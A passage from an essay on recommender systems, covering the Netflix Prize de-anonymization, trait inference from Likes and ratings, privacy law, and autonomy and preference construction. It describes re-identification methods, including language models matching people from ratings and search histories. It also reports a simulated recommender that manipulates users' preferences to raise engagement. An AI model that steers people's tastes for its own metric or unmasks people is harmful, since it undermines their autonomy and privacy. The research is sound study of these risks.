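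The experiments also show a good deal of agreement between users' behaviour and what they say they want. On Facebook, posts that users wanted to see tended to rank higher, and on Twitter people slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. Milli and colleagues would keep engagement data but want platforms to give more weight to stated preferences than they do now. Agan and colleagues suggest that a platform could do this by asking a small sample of users how much they want to see various posts, learning which kinds attract more clicks than those answers would justify, and ranking those kinds lower for everyone.

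This correction assumes that users' answers are a better guide to what is good for them than their clicks. None of these experiments tests that assumption, because none measures what was good for users independently of both. A Twitter user who says she doesn't want to see an angry political tweet may mean that such tweets spoil her evening. She may also value them more than she likes to admit, or be describing the calmer reader she would like to be. Whether her wish to be calmer should count for more than her habits is partly a philosophical question about higher-order preferences.

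Having people use a different feed for a while gives better evidence than asking them about individual tweets, because they can judge the results. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment that compared an engagement ranking, a chronological feed and a ranking that its researchers call "diversified extremity". The diversified ranking moved down posts from unusually prolific users and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive conversation more likely. The team analysed roughly 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week about their experience, their view of online debate and their hostility to the other party. The diversified feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content, and they enjoyed the platform as much as before.

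If engagement had reliably measured what people enjoyed, moving popular but toxic posts down should have made the feed less enjoyable. Participants still had to report their own enjoyment, but they did so after weeks of use, when they had less need to guess what a calmer feed would be like. The experiment shows that people can be content with a feed that departs from their clicks, but not that they would have asked for this one, since the researchers decided what counted as toxic or constructive.

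## Traits and identities users did not disclose

The Twitter and Facebook users in those experiments were willing to say which posts they wanted. People are often less willing to discuss their politics, religion or sexuality, but their film ratings can expose these in two ways. An outsider can work out whose ratings they are, or anyone who holds the ratings can infer something the person never said.

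### Finding a subscriber in the Netflix data

Before publishing the contest data, Netflix replaced customers' names with numbers. It told customers that even if they knew all their own ratings and dates, they "probably couldn't identify them reliably in the data", because it had released only a small sample and altered some of it. Two weeks after the release, two computer scientists at the University of Texas posted a draft paper showing that customers' records could be identified.

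In the 2008 version, *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov imagine an attacker who knows a few films that a subscriber has rated, and roughly when. A chat with a colleague about films might be enough to learn this. Narayanan and Shmatikov took a few ratings from records in the data, added errors, and tested whether a program could match these to the right record.

| What the attacker knows | Subscribers the program can single out |
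|---|---|
| Two ratings, with dates within 3 days | 68% |
| Eight ratings, two possibly wrong, with dates within 14 days | 99% |
| Eight ratings of films outside the 500 most rated, two possibly wrong, without dates | 84% |

When two ratings weren't enough, they still reduced 480,189 candidates to the equivalent of about eight equally likely ones.

So little information is enough because the average customer had rated only about 200 of the 17,770 titles, and people rarely rate the same ones. For most customers, there was nobody else in the data with whom they shared even half of the films that either person had rated. Obscure films narrow the search fastest. Here is a rough calculation of how many customers would fit a description by chance, assuming people choose films independently and spread their ratings evenly over seven years.

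| What the attacker knows | Customers who fit by chance |
|---|---|
| One film that 100,000 customers rated | 100,000 |
| Two such films | 20,800 |
| Two such films, with dates within 14 days | 3 |
| Two films that 500 customers each rated, without dates | 0.5 |

In reality more people would fit, because someone who rates one obscure horror film is likely to rate another. Narayanan and Shmatikov's program gives rarer films more weight, so a film with 100 ratings counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000. It accepts a match only if the best record scores well above the second best. This matters because Netflix had published the records of only about one subscriber in eight, so the person might not be in the data. When the researchers deleted the right record, the program usually found no match.

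The researchers then compared the data with public ratings by a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) and found very strong matches for two of them. They could not confirm these matches, and they say the sample was too small to show how many IMDb users an attacker could find in the data.

One of the two users had rated political documentaries, films about Jesus and two titles with gay themes on Netflix. The researchers deduced his politics from these ratings and made what they call strong guesses about his religious views. They could not have learned either from his IMDb page. Some of their other inferences are much weaker. For example, they suggest that his dislike of *Super Size Me*, a documentary about eating at McDonald's, might be related to his size, but he may just have found the film dull.

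Language models have made this kind of matching easier. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the records of 1,000 Netflix customers and two inaccurate ratings from one of them, and asked it in plain language to find the match. It succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the 2008 method and 53% for Claude 4.5. These rates aren't comparable with the original rates, because finding one person among 1,000 is much easier than among 480,189. In a second test, a model with web access read 40 search histories that AOL had released without names in 2006, and identified ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public sources. The researchers had picked histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests, so most people would be harder to find.

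Models can match people from ordinary writing as well as from structured data such as ratings. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) re-identified users of the discussion site Hacker News from their pseudonymous posts.

### The lawsuit and the cancelled contest

Netflix at first called the Texas researchers' claims "absolutely without merit", as they recall in *An open letter to Netflix from the authors of the de-anonymization paper* (2010). Netflix later planned a second contest with demographic data about its customers. Princeton CITP's *Netflix's Impending (But Still Avoidable) Multi-Million Dollar Privacy Blunder* warned that researchers would be able to use sex, zip code and age to link many of the new records to named people.

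On 17 December 2009, four subscribers sued Netflix in federal court in California. Courthouse News Service's *Class Accuses Netflix of Willful Data Breach* names three of them. The fourth, a lesbian mother from Ohio, sued as Jane Doe because she did not want her "interest in gay- and lesbian-themed films broadcast to the world". According to Proskauer's *Netflix Sued for Largest Voluntary Privacy Breach to Date* (2009), she argued that the data would let people infer her sexual orientation, which would make it harder for her to earn a living and for her children to live in peace.

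The subscribers relied on the Video Privacy Protection Act. According to EPIC's *Video Privacy Protection Act*, Congress passed it in 1988 after a newspaper disclosed Supreme Court nominee Robert Bork's video rental records. The act generally forbids video rental companies to disclose what an identifiable customer has rented without the customer's written consent. The subscribers wanted at least $2,500 for each person in the data, or about $1.2 billion for all 480,189.

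On 12 March 2010, Netflix announced that it had settled the lawsuit and cancelled the second contest, as Lohr (2010) reported in *Netflix Cancels Contest Plans and Settles Suit*. Because of the settlement, the court never decided whether a record that contains only a number identifies a person if an outsider can work out the name.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, had been asking Netflix about the second contest since October 2009. It closed its inquiry on the day of the announcement, without deciding whether Netflix had broken the law. According to the closing letter (Mithal, 2010), Netflix promised to release any future data only to researchers who signed a contract limiting how they used it.

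Narayanan and Shmatikov regretted the cancellation in an open letter. They suggested that Netflix could have used data only from customers who agreed to take part, or let contestants analyse the data through an online system without handing over the records. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher, replied in a comment on the letter that companies would simply stop publishing data. He guessed that Netflix could have got most of the contest's benefit by privately hiring ten teams.

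### Inferring traits from likes

Netflix already knew its customers' names, so removing them from the published data could not limit what the company itself inferred. An outsider who wanted to expose Jane Doe would have had to find her record before guessing her sexual orientation from it, but Netflix already knew which record was hers.

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, tested how well they could predict personal traits from Facebook Likes, the pages and posts people had clicked to show approval. Their 58,466 American volunteers had Liked 55,814 different items. They reduced each person's Likes to 100 numbers with singular value decomposition, a close relative of matrix factorization, and used those numbers to predict traits they already knew from profiles, photographs and surveys.

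| Distinction | Accuracy score |
|---|---|
| African American or Caucasian American | 95% |
| Male or female | 93% |
| Gay or heterosexual, men | 88% |
| Democrat or Republican | 85% |
| Christian or Muslim | 82% |
| Gay or heterosexual, women | 75% |
| Parents together or separated before the user was 21 | 60% |

Avoiding revealing pages would have given users little protection. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked explicitly gay pages such as "Being Gay". The model relied mostly on popular Likes such as Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*, each of which was weak evidence on its own.

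The 88% is the area under the curve (AUC), not the share of men the model labelled correctly. If we pick one gay man and one heterosexual man at random, the model gives the gay man the higher score 88% of the time. With random guessing, this would happen 50% of the time.

Labelling individuals is harder than comparing pairs because gay men are a small minority. In the study, 4.3% of the men counted as gay. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 88% allows a cut-off that classifies about 80% of each group correctly. A stricter cut-off could mislabel only 1% of heterosexual men, but it would miss most gay men.

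| Cut-off | Gay men labelled gay | Heterosexual men labelled gay | Share of "gay" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% right in each group | 344 of 430 | 1,914 of 9,570 | 15% |
| 1% of heterosexual men mislabelled | 109 of 430 | 96 of 9,570 | 53% |

The first cut-off might suit an advertiser, since men on the resulting list are more than three times as likely to be gay as men in general. But the label is probably wrong for any particular man on the list. Kosinski and colleagues point out that even an incorrect prediction could threaten someone's freedom or life in some places.

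The researchers took orientation from the "Interested in" field on users' profiles, so they tested the model only on those who had filled it in. Men who keep their orientation secret may also be more careful about what they like, and the study can't show how well the model would work on them.

Other traits were harder to predict. Likes correlated only 0.17 with self-reported life satisfaction. For openness to experience, a personality trait, the correlation was 0.43. That is close to the 0.50 between people's scores when they take the same questionnaire twice, so Likes predicted people's answers almost as well as their own earlier answers did. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Likes and status updates, also with a correlation of up to 0.43. This accounts for about 18% of the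 variation in income, which leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one person.

### Inferring gender from film ratings

Film ratings reveal some of the same traits. *Recommending with an Agenda* (Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2013) cites an earlier study that predicted gender from film ratings with about 80% accuracy. That may be only a modest improvement on guessing. In the paper's own MovieLens data, men outnumbered women 2.5 to 1, so guessing "man" every time would have been right 71% of the time.

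Bhagat and colleagues studied what a dishonest recommender system could do. Many services ask new users to rate a few films to make better recommendations. A company could secretly choose the films whose ratings best reveal gender. To find these films, the researchers added separate offsets for men and women to each film in a matrix factorization model.

Suppose women give a film 4.2 stars on average and men give it 3.4. A new user gives it 4. If ratings in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one star, a woman is e^((0.6² − 0.2²)/2), or about 1.17, times as likely as a man to give this rating. This is very weak evidence, but if the user rates ten such films in the same way, and the ratings are independent, the odds are about 5 to 1 that the user is a woman. Bhagat and colleagues' model also allows for ratings that are not independent, since a fan of one musical will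 probably like others.

With complete rating histories, the best method tested had an AUC of 87% for gender on MovieLens and 91% for whether a user was over 35. From ratings of 50 television programmes, it distinguished Democrats from Republicans with an AUC of 78%. The proposed method, using just 20 chosen films, came reasonably close to methods that used complete histories. Predictions of users' ratings were about as accurate as if the company had asked about films at random, so users would have had little reason to suspect anything. However, the test used existing ratings, so it could include only films people had already rated, and real users might not have seen the revealing ones.

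Users could try to protect themselves by altering their records. *Making Alice Appear Like Bob* (2024) tested a program that adds or removes items to make a user's gender harder to infer, and found that recommendations became only slightly worse.

Bhagat and colleagues needed ratings from many people whose gender they knew. Language models can infer some traits from a person's writing without data collected for that purpose. *Beyond PII* (2025) describes research in which models inferred location, age, income and sex from text. *Position* (2025) recounts how people uploaded photographs of dim bars and ordinary street corners to ChatGPT in April 2025, and it often identified the locations correctly. The same paper found that only 5.8% of the published privacy research it reviewed dealt with such inferences.

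### How the law treats inferred traits

The US video privacy law mainly restricts whom a company may tell about a customer's rentals. If Netflix had used Jane Doe's ratings to guess her sexual orientation and choose films for her, it would not have disclosed her rentals to anyone.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing data that reveal traits such as a person's political opinions, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In 2022, the EU Court of Justice decided in case C-184/20 that the ban also covers data that reveal such a trait only indirectly. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. These could name a spouse or partner, from which a reader could deduce the person's sexual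 orientation. The court therefore held that publishing the name counted as processing sensitive data.

By the same reasoning, a viewing history that reveals someone's sexuality would be sensitive too. But a partner's name usually makes the inference nearly certain, whereas the first cut-off in the table is wrong for 85% of the men it labels gay. The court did not say how reliable an inference has to be. If weak evidence is enough, almost any record of what people watch or like is sensitive, and most personalisation would need explicit consent or another exception. Companies could freely guess at traits from Likes if the inference has to be nearly certain. Lawyers could instead ask whether the company makes the inference, which would distinguish a service that only predicts ratings from one that sorts its customers by religion.

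In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other laws, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. They want to keep the current definition of personal data and clarify the rules on pseudonymisation, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Replacing customers' names with numbers, as Netflix did, is a form of pseudonymisation. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, criticises the position for weakening data protection and opening up personal data for AI training. The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the law has not yet changed.

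### Is inference harmful if nobody else finds out?

Netflix can infer that Jane Doe likes films with lesbian characters and recommend more films she'll enjoy without anyone else learning anything about her. It doesn't have to label her, because matrix factorization can predict her ratings without a factor called "lesbian". Inferring her sexuality from the factors takes an extra step, which usually uses data from people who have disclosed theirs.

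Some readers of Lohr's article thought that publishing the data had done little harm. One argued that Netflix carried no really embarrassing titles and that people happily list their favourite films on social networks. Another replied that in China, people could face serious consequences for watching films about the Dalai Lama. Narayanan and Shmatikov accept that many subscribers don't mind sharing their ratings, but they argue that privacy should be judged by whether the data could expose anyone, even if the average subscriber has nothing to hide.

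Their argument is stronger against publishing records than against using them privately to recommend films. But recommendations can also disclose what a company has inferred. Kosinski and colleagues describe an American retailer that used shopping records to predict which customers were pregnant and sent them offers. Vouchers for prenatal vitamins could reveal an unmarried woman's pregnancy to her family, or lead them to believe she was pregnant when she wasn't. Similarly, a man's housemates could see a row of teenage romances on a shared Netflix account and learn of a taste he would rather keep private.

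A company may also keep the records long after the customer has forgotten them, and someone else may obtain them or find a new use for them. Customers who rated films in 2005 could not have known that Netflix would publish their ratings in 2006, or that two decades later a language model could match them when given a few plain instructions.

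## What inferred preferences mean for autonomy

A company that accurately infers someone's tastes can influence how that person lives, even if it never discloses what it inferred. Philosophers discuss this as a question of autonomy, which roughly means directing your life by desires and reasons you accept as your own. In *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, Varshney (2020) points out that several ethical frameworks for AI include respect for autonomy, but that nobody had defined precisely what it requires of a recommender system.

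Nadia, a hypothetical viewer, adds documentaries to her list on a streaming service every Sunday and watches action films on weekday evenings. A service that ranks titles by how likely she is to play them will fill her homepage with action films. Whether this respects her autonomy depends on what we think her viewing shows about her.

### Saving effort and widening choice

The case in favour of inference is simple:

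1. Nobody can look through thousands of titles, so everyone needs some kind of filter.
2. A filter that predicts Nadia's responses will find more films that suit her than one that treats all viewers alike.
3. People are better able to direct their lives when they can find options that suit them.
4. Accurate inference therefore supports autonomy.

Schuster and Lazar (2024) criticize recommender systems in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, but they think that people now need such systems to act effectively online, and that a well-designed one could help people attend to what matters. When a system infers her preferences, Nadia also doesn't have to fill in questionnaires, and she might discover a Korean action film she would never have searched for.

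There is better evidence that recommendations help people find things than that they help people direct their lives. Many Netflix members watch a film only because the service recommended it, but they may be no better off for watching it. The argument also leaves open what the service should do when someone's desires conflict. For example, better predictions of what Nadia will play make her weeknights easier without helping with her Sunday plans.

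### Desires that people endorse

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Course notes from Pomona College quote his description of an unwilling addict, who takes the drug but feels moved by "a force other than his own". Frankfurt contrasts the addict with a "wanton", who may have conflicting desires but doesn't care which one moves him to act.

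Nadia's viewing record is compatible with at least three attitudes to her own desires.

| Nadia's attitude | What she plays on Tuesday | What she wants to be drawn to on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Contented | Action film | Action films |
| Unwilling | Action film | Documentaries |
| Wanton | Action film | She has no view |

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, uses Frankfurt's distinction to argue that recommender systems make it harder for people to be authentic. Brown's argument runs roughly as follows:

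1. Being authentic requires acting on desires that one endorses on reflection.
2. Recommender systems rely mainly on behaviour, such as clicks and viewing time.
3. This behaviour doesn't show which desires a person endorses.
4. Recommendations influence what people do.
5. Recommender systems therefore encourage people to act on desires they don't endorse.

Brown supports the claim about behaviour with the example of a user who scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. The user might like such videos, find them eye-catching but a waste of time, or be watching out of hatred. They might also have stopped because their spouse was talking to them. Schuster and Lazar similarly describe someone who clicks on headlines about forgotten celebrities but would prefer not to be the kind of person who does.

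These examples show that a system can miss what people endorse, but not that it pushes people away from what they endorse. For that to follow, the desires people don't endorse must also produce more engagement than the ones they do. The Twitter experiment supports this for political tweets, but not for tweets overall. If Nadia is contented, a homepage full of action films serves both her first-order and her second-order desires.

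The best reply to Brown is that some behaviour does show what people endorse. Brown describes an experiment in which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. Without being paid to, 78% of the participants set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks. The experiment reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Setting a limit is behaviour that gives good evidence of how people want to behave later.

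Saving a title, returning to a site and blocking an account may also be evidence of endorsement, though some are better evidence than others. Returning to a site may not show endorsement, since an unwilling addict returns every day. Someone might block an account because they never want to see it again or because they enjoy it too much. Nadia gives up nothing by adding a documentary to a list, so doing that shows less commitment than setting a limit that will stop her from watching something else. Brown's premise is therefore plausible for viewing time but too strong for behaviour in general.

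Platforms also don't rank purely by engagement. Brown quotes a simplified scoring formula by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray:

score = P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × expected viewing time − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

Suppose a program gives a piece of celebrity gossip 2.5 points for engagement and a news report 1.4. If the program estimates a 20% chance that the gossip is clickbait, it subtracts 2 points, which puts the gossip below the report. This helps readers who regret clicking on gossip. But the gossip gets the same penalty for readers who enjoy it without regret, because the platform chose one set of weights for everyone.

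### Ranking for someone's better self

Suppose the service infers that Nadia watches action films but would rather not, and starts putting documentaries at the top of her homepage on weeknights. If the inference is right, this may help her do what she wants. If she is content with action films, the service is making it harder for a tired adult to find the film she wants, for the sake of an ideal she doesn't hold. This is the objection from paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good.

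The company would be judging which of Nadia's desires are really hers, and people tend to let their own values influence such judgments. The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes research on how people judge someone who rejects one of their own desires. They tend to count the desire as part of the person's true self when it is for something good, but not when it is for something bad. A designer who thinks documentaries are better than action films might therefore be too quick to conclude that the real Nadia is the one who makes lists on Sundays.

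It also isn't obvious that second-order desires should have the final say. Nadia might want to want documentaries only because she is a snob, and she might wish she weren't one. That would be a third-order desire, and we could ask about a fourth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt first answered this worry by appealing to a person's "decisive commitments", and later to their satisfaction with their motives, meaning they feel no "restlessness or resistance". Another version of the notes contrasts this with Gary Watson's view that what matters is whether people judge that an action makes sense in terms of their values.

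These accounts can lead to different conclusions about Nadia. If she sincerely judges that documentaries are a better use of her evenings but watches action films without inner resistance, she seems to pass Frankfurt's later test and fail Watson's. Killmister argues in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that theories based on endorsement have trouble with certain kinds of people, and that two forms of endorsement each contribute to autonomy. To rank by Nadia's better self, a service would have to choose between such theories as well as collect better data.

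The objection still doesn't justify ranking by plays. Every homepage has to put something first, and ranking by plays favours what Nadia wants on Tuesday evening over what she wants on Sunday. It would be better to let her decide. If she asks for documentaries on weeknights and can cancel the request at any time, the service follows her judgment about which desire should take priority and doesn't need a theory of her true self.

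Schuster and Lazar would still have a reservation about a service that always put the right things first. In their example, someone reads a depressed friend's posts only because a feed displays them. If the posts stopped appearing, this person would forget about the friend, so they aren't paying attention out of friendship. Similarly, if Nadia watches a documentary only because it is at the top of the page, she may be no closer to acting on her own reasons.

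This matters less for films than for friends, since nobody has a duty to watch a documentary. Schuster and Lazar also accept that someone who uses a feed to keep up with a friend may do so out of real concern, and would notice if the posts stopped. By the same reasoning, if Nadia asked for the documentaries and would complain about losing them, the service is helping her carry out her own decision.

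### Learning about oneself from recommendations

Brown thinks that recommender systems can also make people more authentic, by helping them understand themselves:

1. To act on the desires they endorse, people need to understand themselves.
2. People learn about themselves from others as well as by introspection.
3. Recommendations can show people whom they behave like.
4. Recommendations can therefore help people become more authentic.

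Brown gives the real example of Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. Spotify had also suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". If the recommendations came from her own viewing and listening, they contained information about her that she had not yet put into words.

The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to people relying on algorithms to learn what is in their own minds. Doyle gives the example of a health band that estimates its wearer's emotions from their tone of voice. Someone who said "I'm angry, my band has informed me so" would be treating their own feelings as something to be determined from statistics about other people. Doyle argues that people who defer in this way stop making up their own minds.

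Brown replies that House didn't defer to Netflix. The recommendations prompted a question, and she answered it herself. Doyle also limits the objection to pure deference and allows that people can consider an algorithm's output along with their other evidence. This seems the right approach, because even a fairly accurate model can be wrong about most of the people it puts in a small group, as the calculation for Facebook Likes showed.

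A more serious problem is that people may misunderstand why they saw an item. Brown imagines Farah, who comes from a conservative Muslim family but considers herself a progressive Muslim. Her feed contains a lot of content for conservative Muslim women, so she concludes that she must behave like one and starts to limit contact with her conservative relatives. But the platform may have shown her the posts mainly because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. In that case, she would be trying to overcome a conservative side that she doesn't have.

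Farah's case is invented, so it shows how recommendations could mislead someone, not how often they do. House's experience is also only one case, and we don't know exactly why Netflix recommended those series to her. Brown cites research in which social media users developed their own, often inaccurate, theories of how their feeds worked.

A label can also become true because someone accepts it. Suppose Nadia sees many rows of action films and decides that she is "an action person". She stops adding documentaries to her list, and her record then fits the label better. The service may have shown her those rows partly because her brother uses her account, or because action films were popular that month.

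Brown therefore wants recommender systems to explain their recommendations, and argues that "users like you watched this" isn't enough. Farah needs to know whether the platform matches her with other users because of what she reads or because of where she lives.

When a recommendation comes from matrix factorization, an explanation based on the user's viewing history is more trustworthy than one based on the model's factors. Saying that a user scores highly on a factor called "escapism" describes one arbitrary choice of axes, and the name is somebody's guess. A list of the films in her viewing history that contributed most to the recommendation avoids this problem, and she can also notice if someone else, such as her brother, watched some of them.

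### Preferences that depend on the question

So far we have assumed that Nadia has some preference, first-order or second-order, before anyone asks about it. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviews evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering questions about them.

In an experiment in a Las Vegas casino, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets. A typical pair had these terms, with chips worth 25 cents each.

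| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12, to win 12 chips | 1/12, to lose 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Riskier bet | 2/12, to win 79 chips | 10/12, to lose 5 chips | 9 chips |

When people chose between two bets, they picked each about equally often. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put a higher price on the riskier one. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% still priced the riskier one higher. Slovic's explanation is that choosing makes people focus on the chances of winning, while naming a price makes them start from the amount they could win.

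The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this result. They allowed for thirteen possible flaws, including that people might behave oddly around psychologists, but the reversals remained. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

In another experiment in Slovic's review, which is closer to Nadia's case, people tended to choose cleaner air over a computer upgrade but put a higher price on the upgrade, and 41% reversed their preference in this way. The researchers had predicted this because making a choice leads people to look for reasons, and the reasons for wanting clean air are nobler. Nadia might likewise think about what is worth watching when she makes her list, but not when she picks a film on Tuesday.

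The argument against a fixed taste is then:

1. If people had fixed preferences and could report them, equivalent ways of asking would put the options in the same order.
2. Equivalent ways of asking often put them in different orders.
3. We have no general reason to treat one way of asking as the one that reveals the truth.
4. In such cases, neither what people say nor what they do uncovers a fixed preference.

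The main reply is that this doesn't apply to everything people like. Slovic limits the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. Films are usually simpler and more familiar. MovieLens members who rated a film twice, usually years apart, gave it much the same rating both times. Some may have remembered their first rating, but it is hard to see how people could be so consistent if they invented their opinions each time.

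A "latent preference" is only a fairly stable tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of question or situation. Matrix factorization can summarise such a tendency, but the summary depends on which responses we use. Here is what three accurate models might predict for Nadia.

| Responses used for training | What the model predicts | Nadia's likely favourites |
|---|---|---|
| Additions to lists | What she will plan to watch | Documentaries |
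| Plays | What she will start watching | Action films |
| Ratings | How she will judge a film afterwards | Good films of both kinds |

No single one of these models reveals a viewer's real taste. If she lists, plays, finishes and praises one director's films, we can say that she likes that director. If the models give different results, we can say what she tends to do in each situation, but there may be no further fact about what she prefers overall.

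This weakens the claim that recommender systems know people better than they know themselves, because there may be no settled preference to know. Nadia's wishes are still her own, though. Brown accepts that people construct some of their desires, and imagines an unhappy lawyer who doesn't discover that she wants to paint until a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer. The question helped to create the desire, but the lawyer can still reflect on that desire and endorse it.

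The idea that preferences are constructed does give more responsibility to whoever asks about them. Slovic cites a proposal that survey designers should see themselves as architects, who help to build preferences, rather than archaeologists, who dig them up. He also cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who thinks that doctors help to construct their patients' preferences and so must do it consciously and without dominating them. A streaming service that asked Nadia what she wanted to learn about would probably get a different answer from one that asked how she wanted to relax, and both answers could be sincere.

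### Recommendations that change what people want

If a single question can affect what someone prefers, a homepage that they see every evening might affect it more. This suggests another argument:

1. Recommendations change what people want.
2. Companies choose recommendations partly to serve their own interests.
3. A desire is less fully a person's own if a company produced it for its own purposes by means the person wouldn't accept.
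4. Recommendations can therefore reduce autonomy even if they always match what people currently want.

The premise that recommendations change what people want could refer to their expectations of a particular film or to their tastes in general. Experiments on real people have mostly tested the effect on expectations.

*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment on MovieLens from March to October 2021. For each of 1,006 members, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them at random into three groups with similar predictions. The site could recommend films from only one group. In a survey, the researchers asked members what rating they expected to give films from that group and from a second group, and how sure they were. The third group served as a control. Because the survey reminded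 members of a film without recommending it, the researchers could measure the effect of a reminder separately.

| Group of films | Share watched, strict measure | Share watched, counting all new ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Survey only | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Survey and recommendation | 3.2% | 3.6% |

The strict measure used members' reports of when they had watched a film, because members may rate a film years after seeing it. By either measure, recommendations had a clear effect beyond that of the reminder.

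Recommendations changed what members expected much less than the summary in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* suggests. Aridor and colleagues found no detectable average change in how sure members were, or in how close their expected ratings were to the site's predictions, but the effect depended on how unsure members had been. For the most uncertain members, the estimates imply that a recommendation moved the expected rating about a twentieth of a star closer to the prediction.

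By a rough calculation, the measured changes in belief account for less than a tenth of the extra viewing. Members were 1.1 percentage points more likely to watch a film when they expected to rate it one star higher, so an increase of a twentieth of a star would add about 0.06 points. The small gain in certainty would add another 0.05, while recommendations raised viewing by at least 1.2 points. The true share is probably higher, because members whom a recommendation convinced may have watched the film before the next survey, after which they were no longer asked what they expected.

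Recommendations also raised the chance that a member opened a film's details page from 1.2% to 5.7%. The page had a synopsis, cast list and trailer. MovieLens sells nothing, and it openly displayed its predicted ratings. This looks like ordinary persuasion, in which people get information and decide for themselves.

The experiment suggests how someone's viewing might narrow even if their tastes stay the same, though it doesn't show that anyone's general tastes changed. Members were more likely to watch films they felt sure about, and there was some evidence that watching a film made them surer about similar ones. After fifty action films, Nadia knows roughly what to expect from the next one, but she is less sure what to expect from a documentary.

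*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studied changes in tastes themselves, but only in simulated users. Each user's preferences could shift towards those that seemed easier to satisfy with what the user expected the system to offer. The researchers also made users with certain preferences more predictable, so a system could get more engagement by shifting users towards those preferences.

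They compared a system that maximised immediate engagement with one trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to maximise engagement over time. They then scored each system's choices by the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| System | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
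|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for changing preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system scored best on the usual measure, but what it gave users had slightly negative value by the standards they had started with. Adding the other two scores to the training goal largely prevented this, but reduced engagement somewhat.

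These numbers show that a system could gain by changing people's tastes, if those tastes change as the model assumes. They don't show that Netflix or any other service does this. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which the long-term system would act on this incentive. They also wrote in 2022 that no one had yet measured how much systems manipulate people's preferences in practice.

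Even a real change in taste would not always be manipulation. Brown cites Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities to steer them towards the manipulator's ends. They give the example of a leaked Facebook strategy document about detecting when young people feel "stressed" or "defeated", feelings that advertisers could exploit.

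By this definition, showing Nadia a trailer is persuasion. If a service secretly worked out that she can't stop watching after a bad day at work, and saved its most gripping series for those evenings to keep her subscribed, that would be manipulation. A program trained to maximise viewing might arrive at the same timing without anyone planning it, so we can't rule out the problem just by asking what the designers intended.

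As a precaution, Carroll and colleagues penalize any large shift away from a user's starting preferences, or from those they would have developed with random recommendations. They acknowledge that a system shouldn't try to keep people's preferences static. Nadia might start a documentary about octopuses, love it, and find a year later that she has lost interest in action films. If she hoped for that change when she made her list, a system that protected her old tastes would hinder it.

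## Ways of asking users and whether they work

If Nadia asks for documentaries on weeknights, the service has to turn her request into a ranking of titles. Most ranking programs score each item using records of behaviour, and have no obvious place for a sentence like "fewer action films, please". Companies can use stated preferences to train the program that computes the scores, to change the score of a particular item, or to add and remove items directly.

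Star and thumb ratings are the oldest way of asking users, and matrix factorization learns from them directly. But people have to keep giving them, and even MovieLens members ignored nearly all of the site's requests for forecasts. Social media companies have the same problem, with far more items to rate. In April 2021 Facebook announced that it would use direct feedback more to learn which posts people found most valuable, as Benton reported in *Facebook is going to ask you more often what you want* (2021).

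### Training a feed on questionnaires

Engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, describe a way to use such answers in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). Under some videos, the app asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" Viewers can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain" while the video keeps playing. The question appears only after they have watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point.

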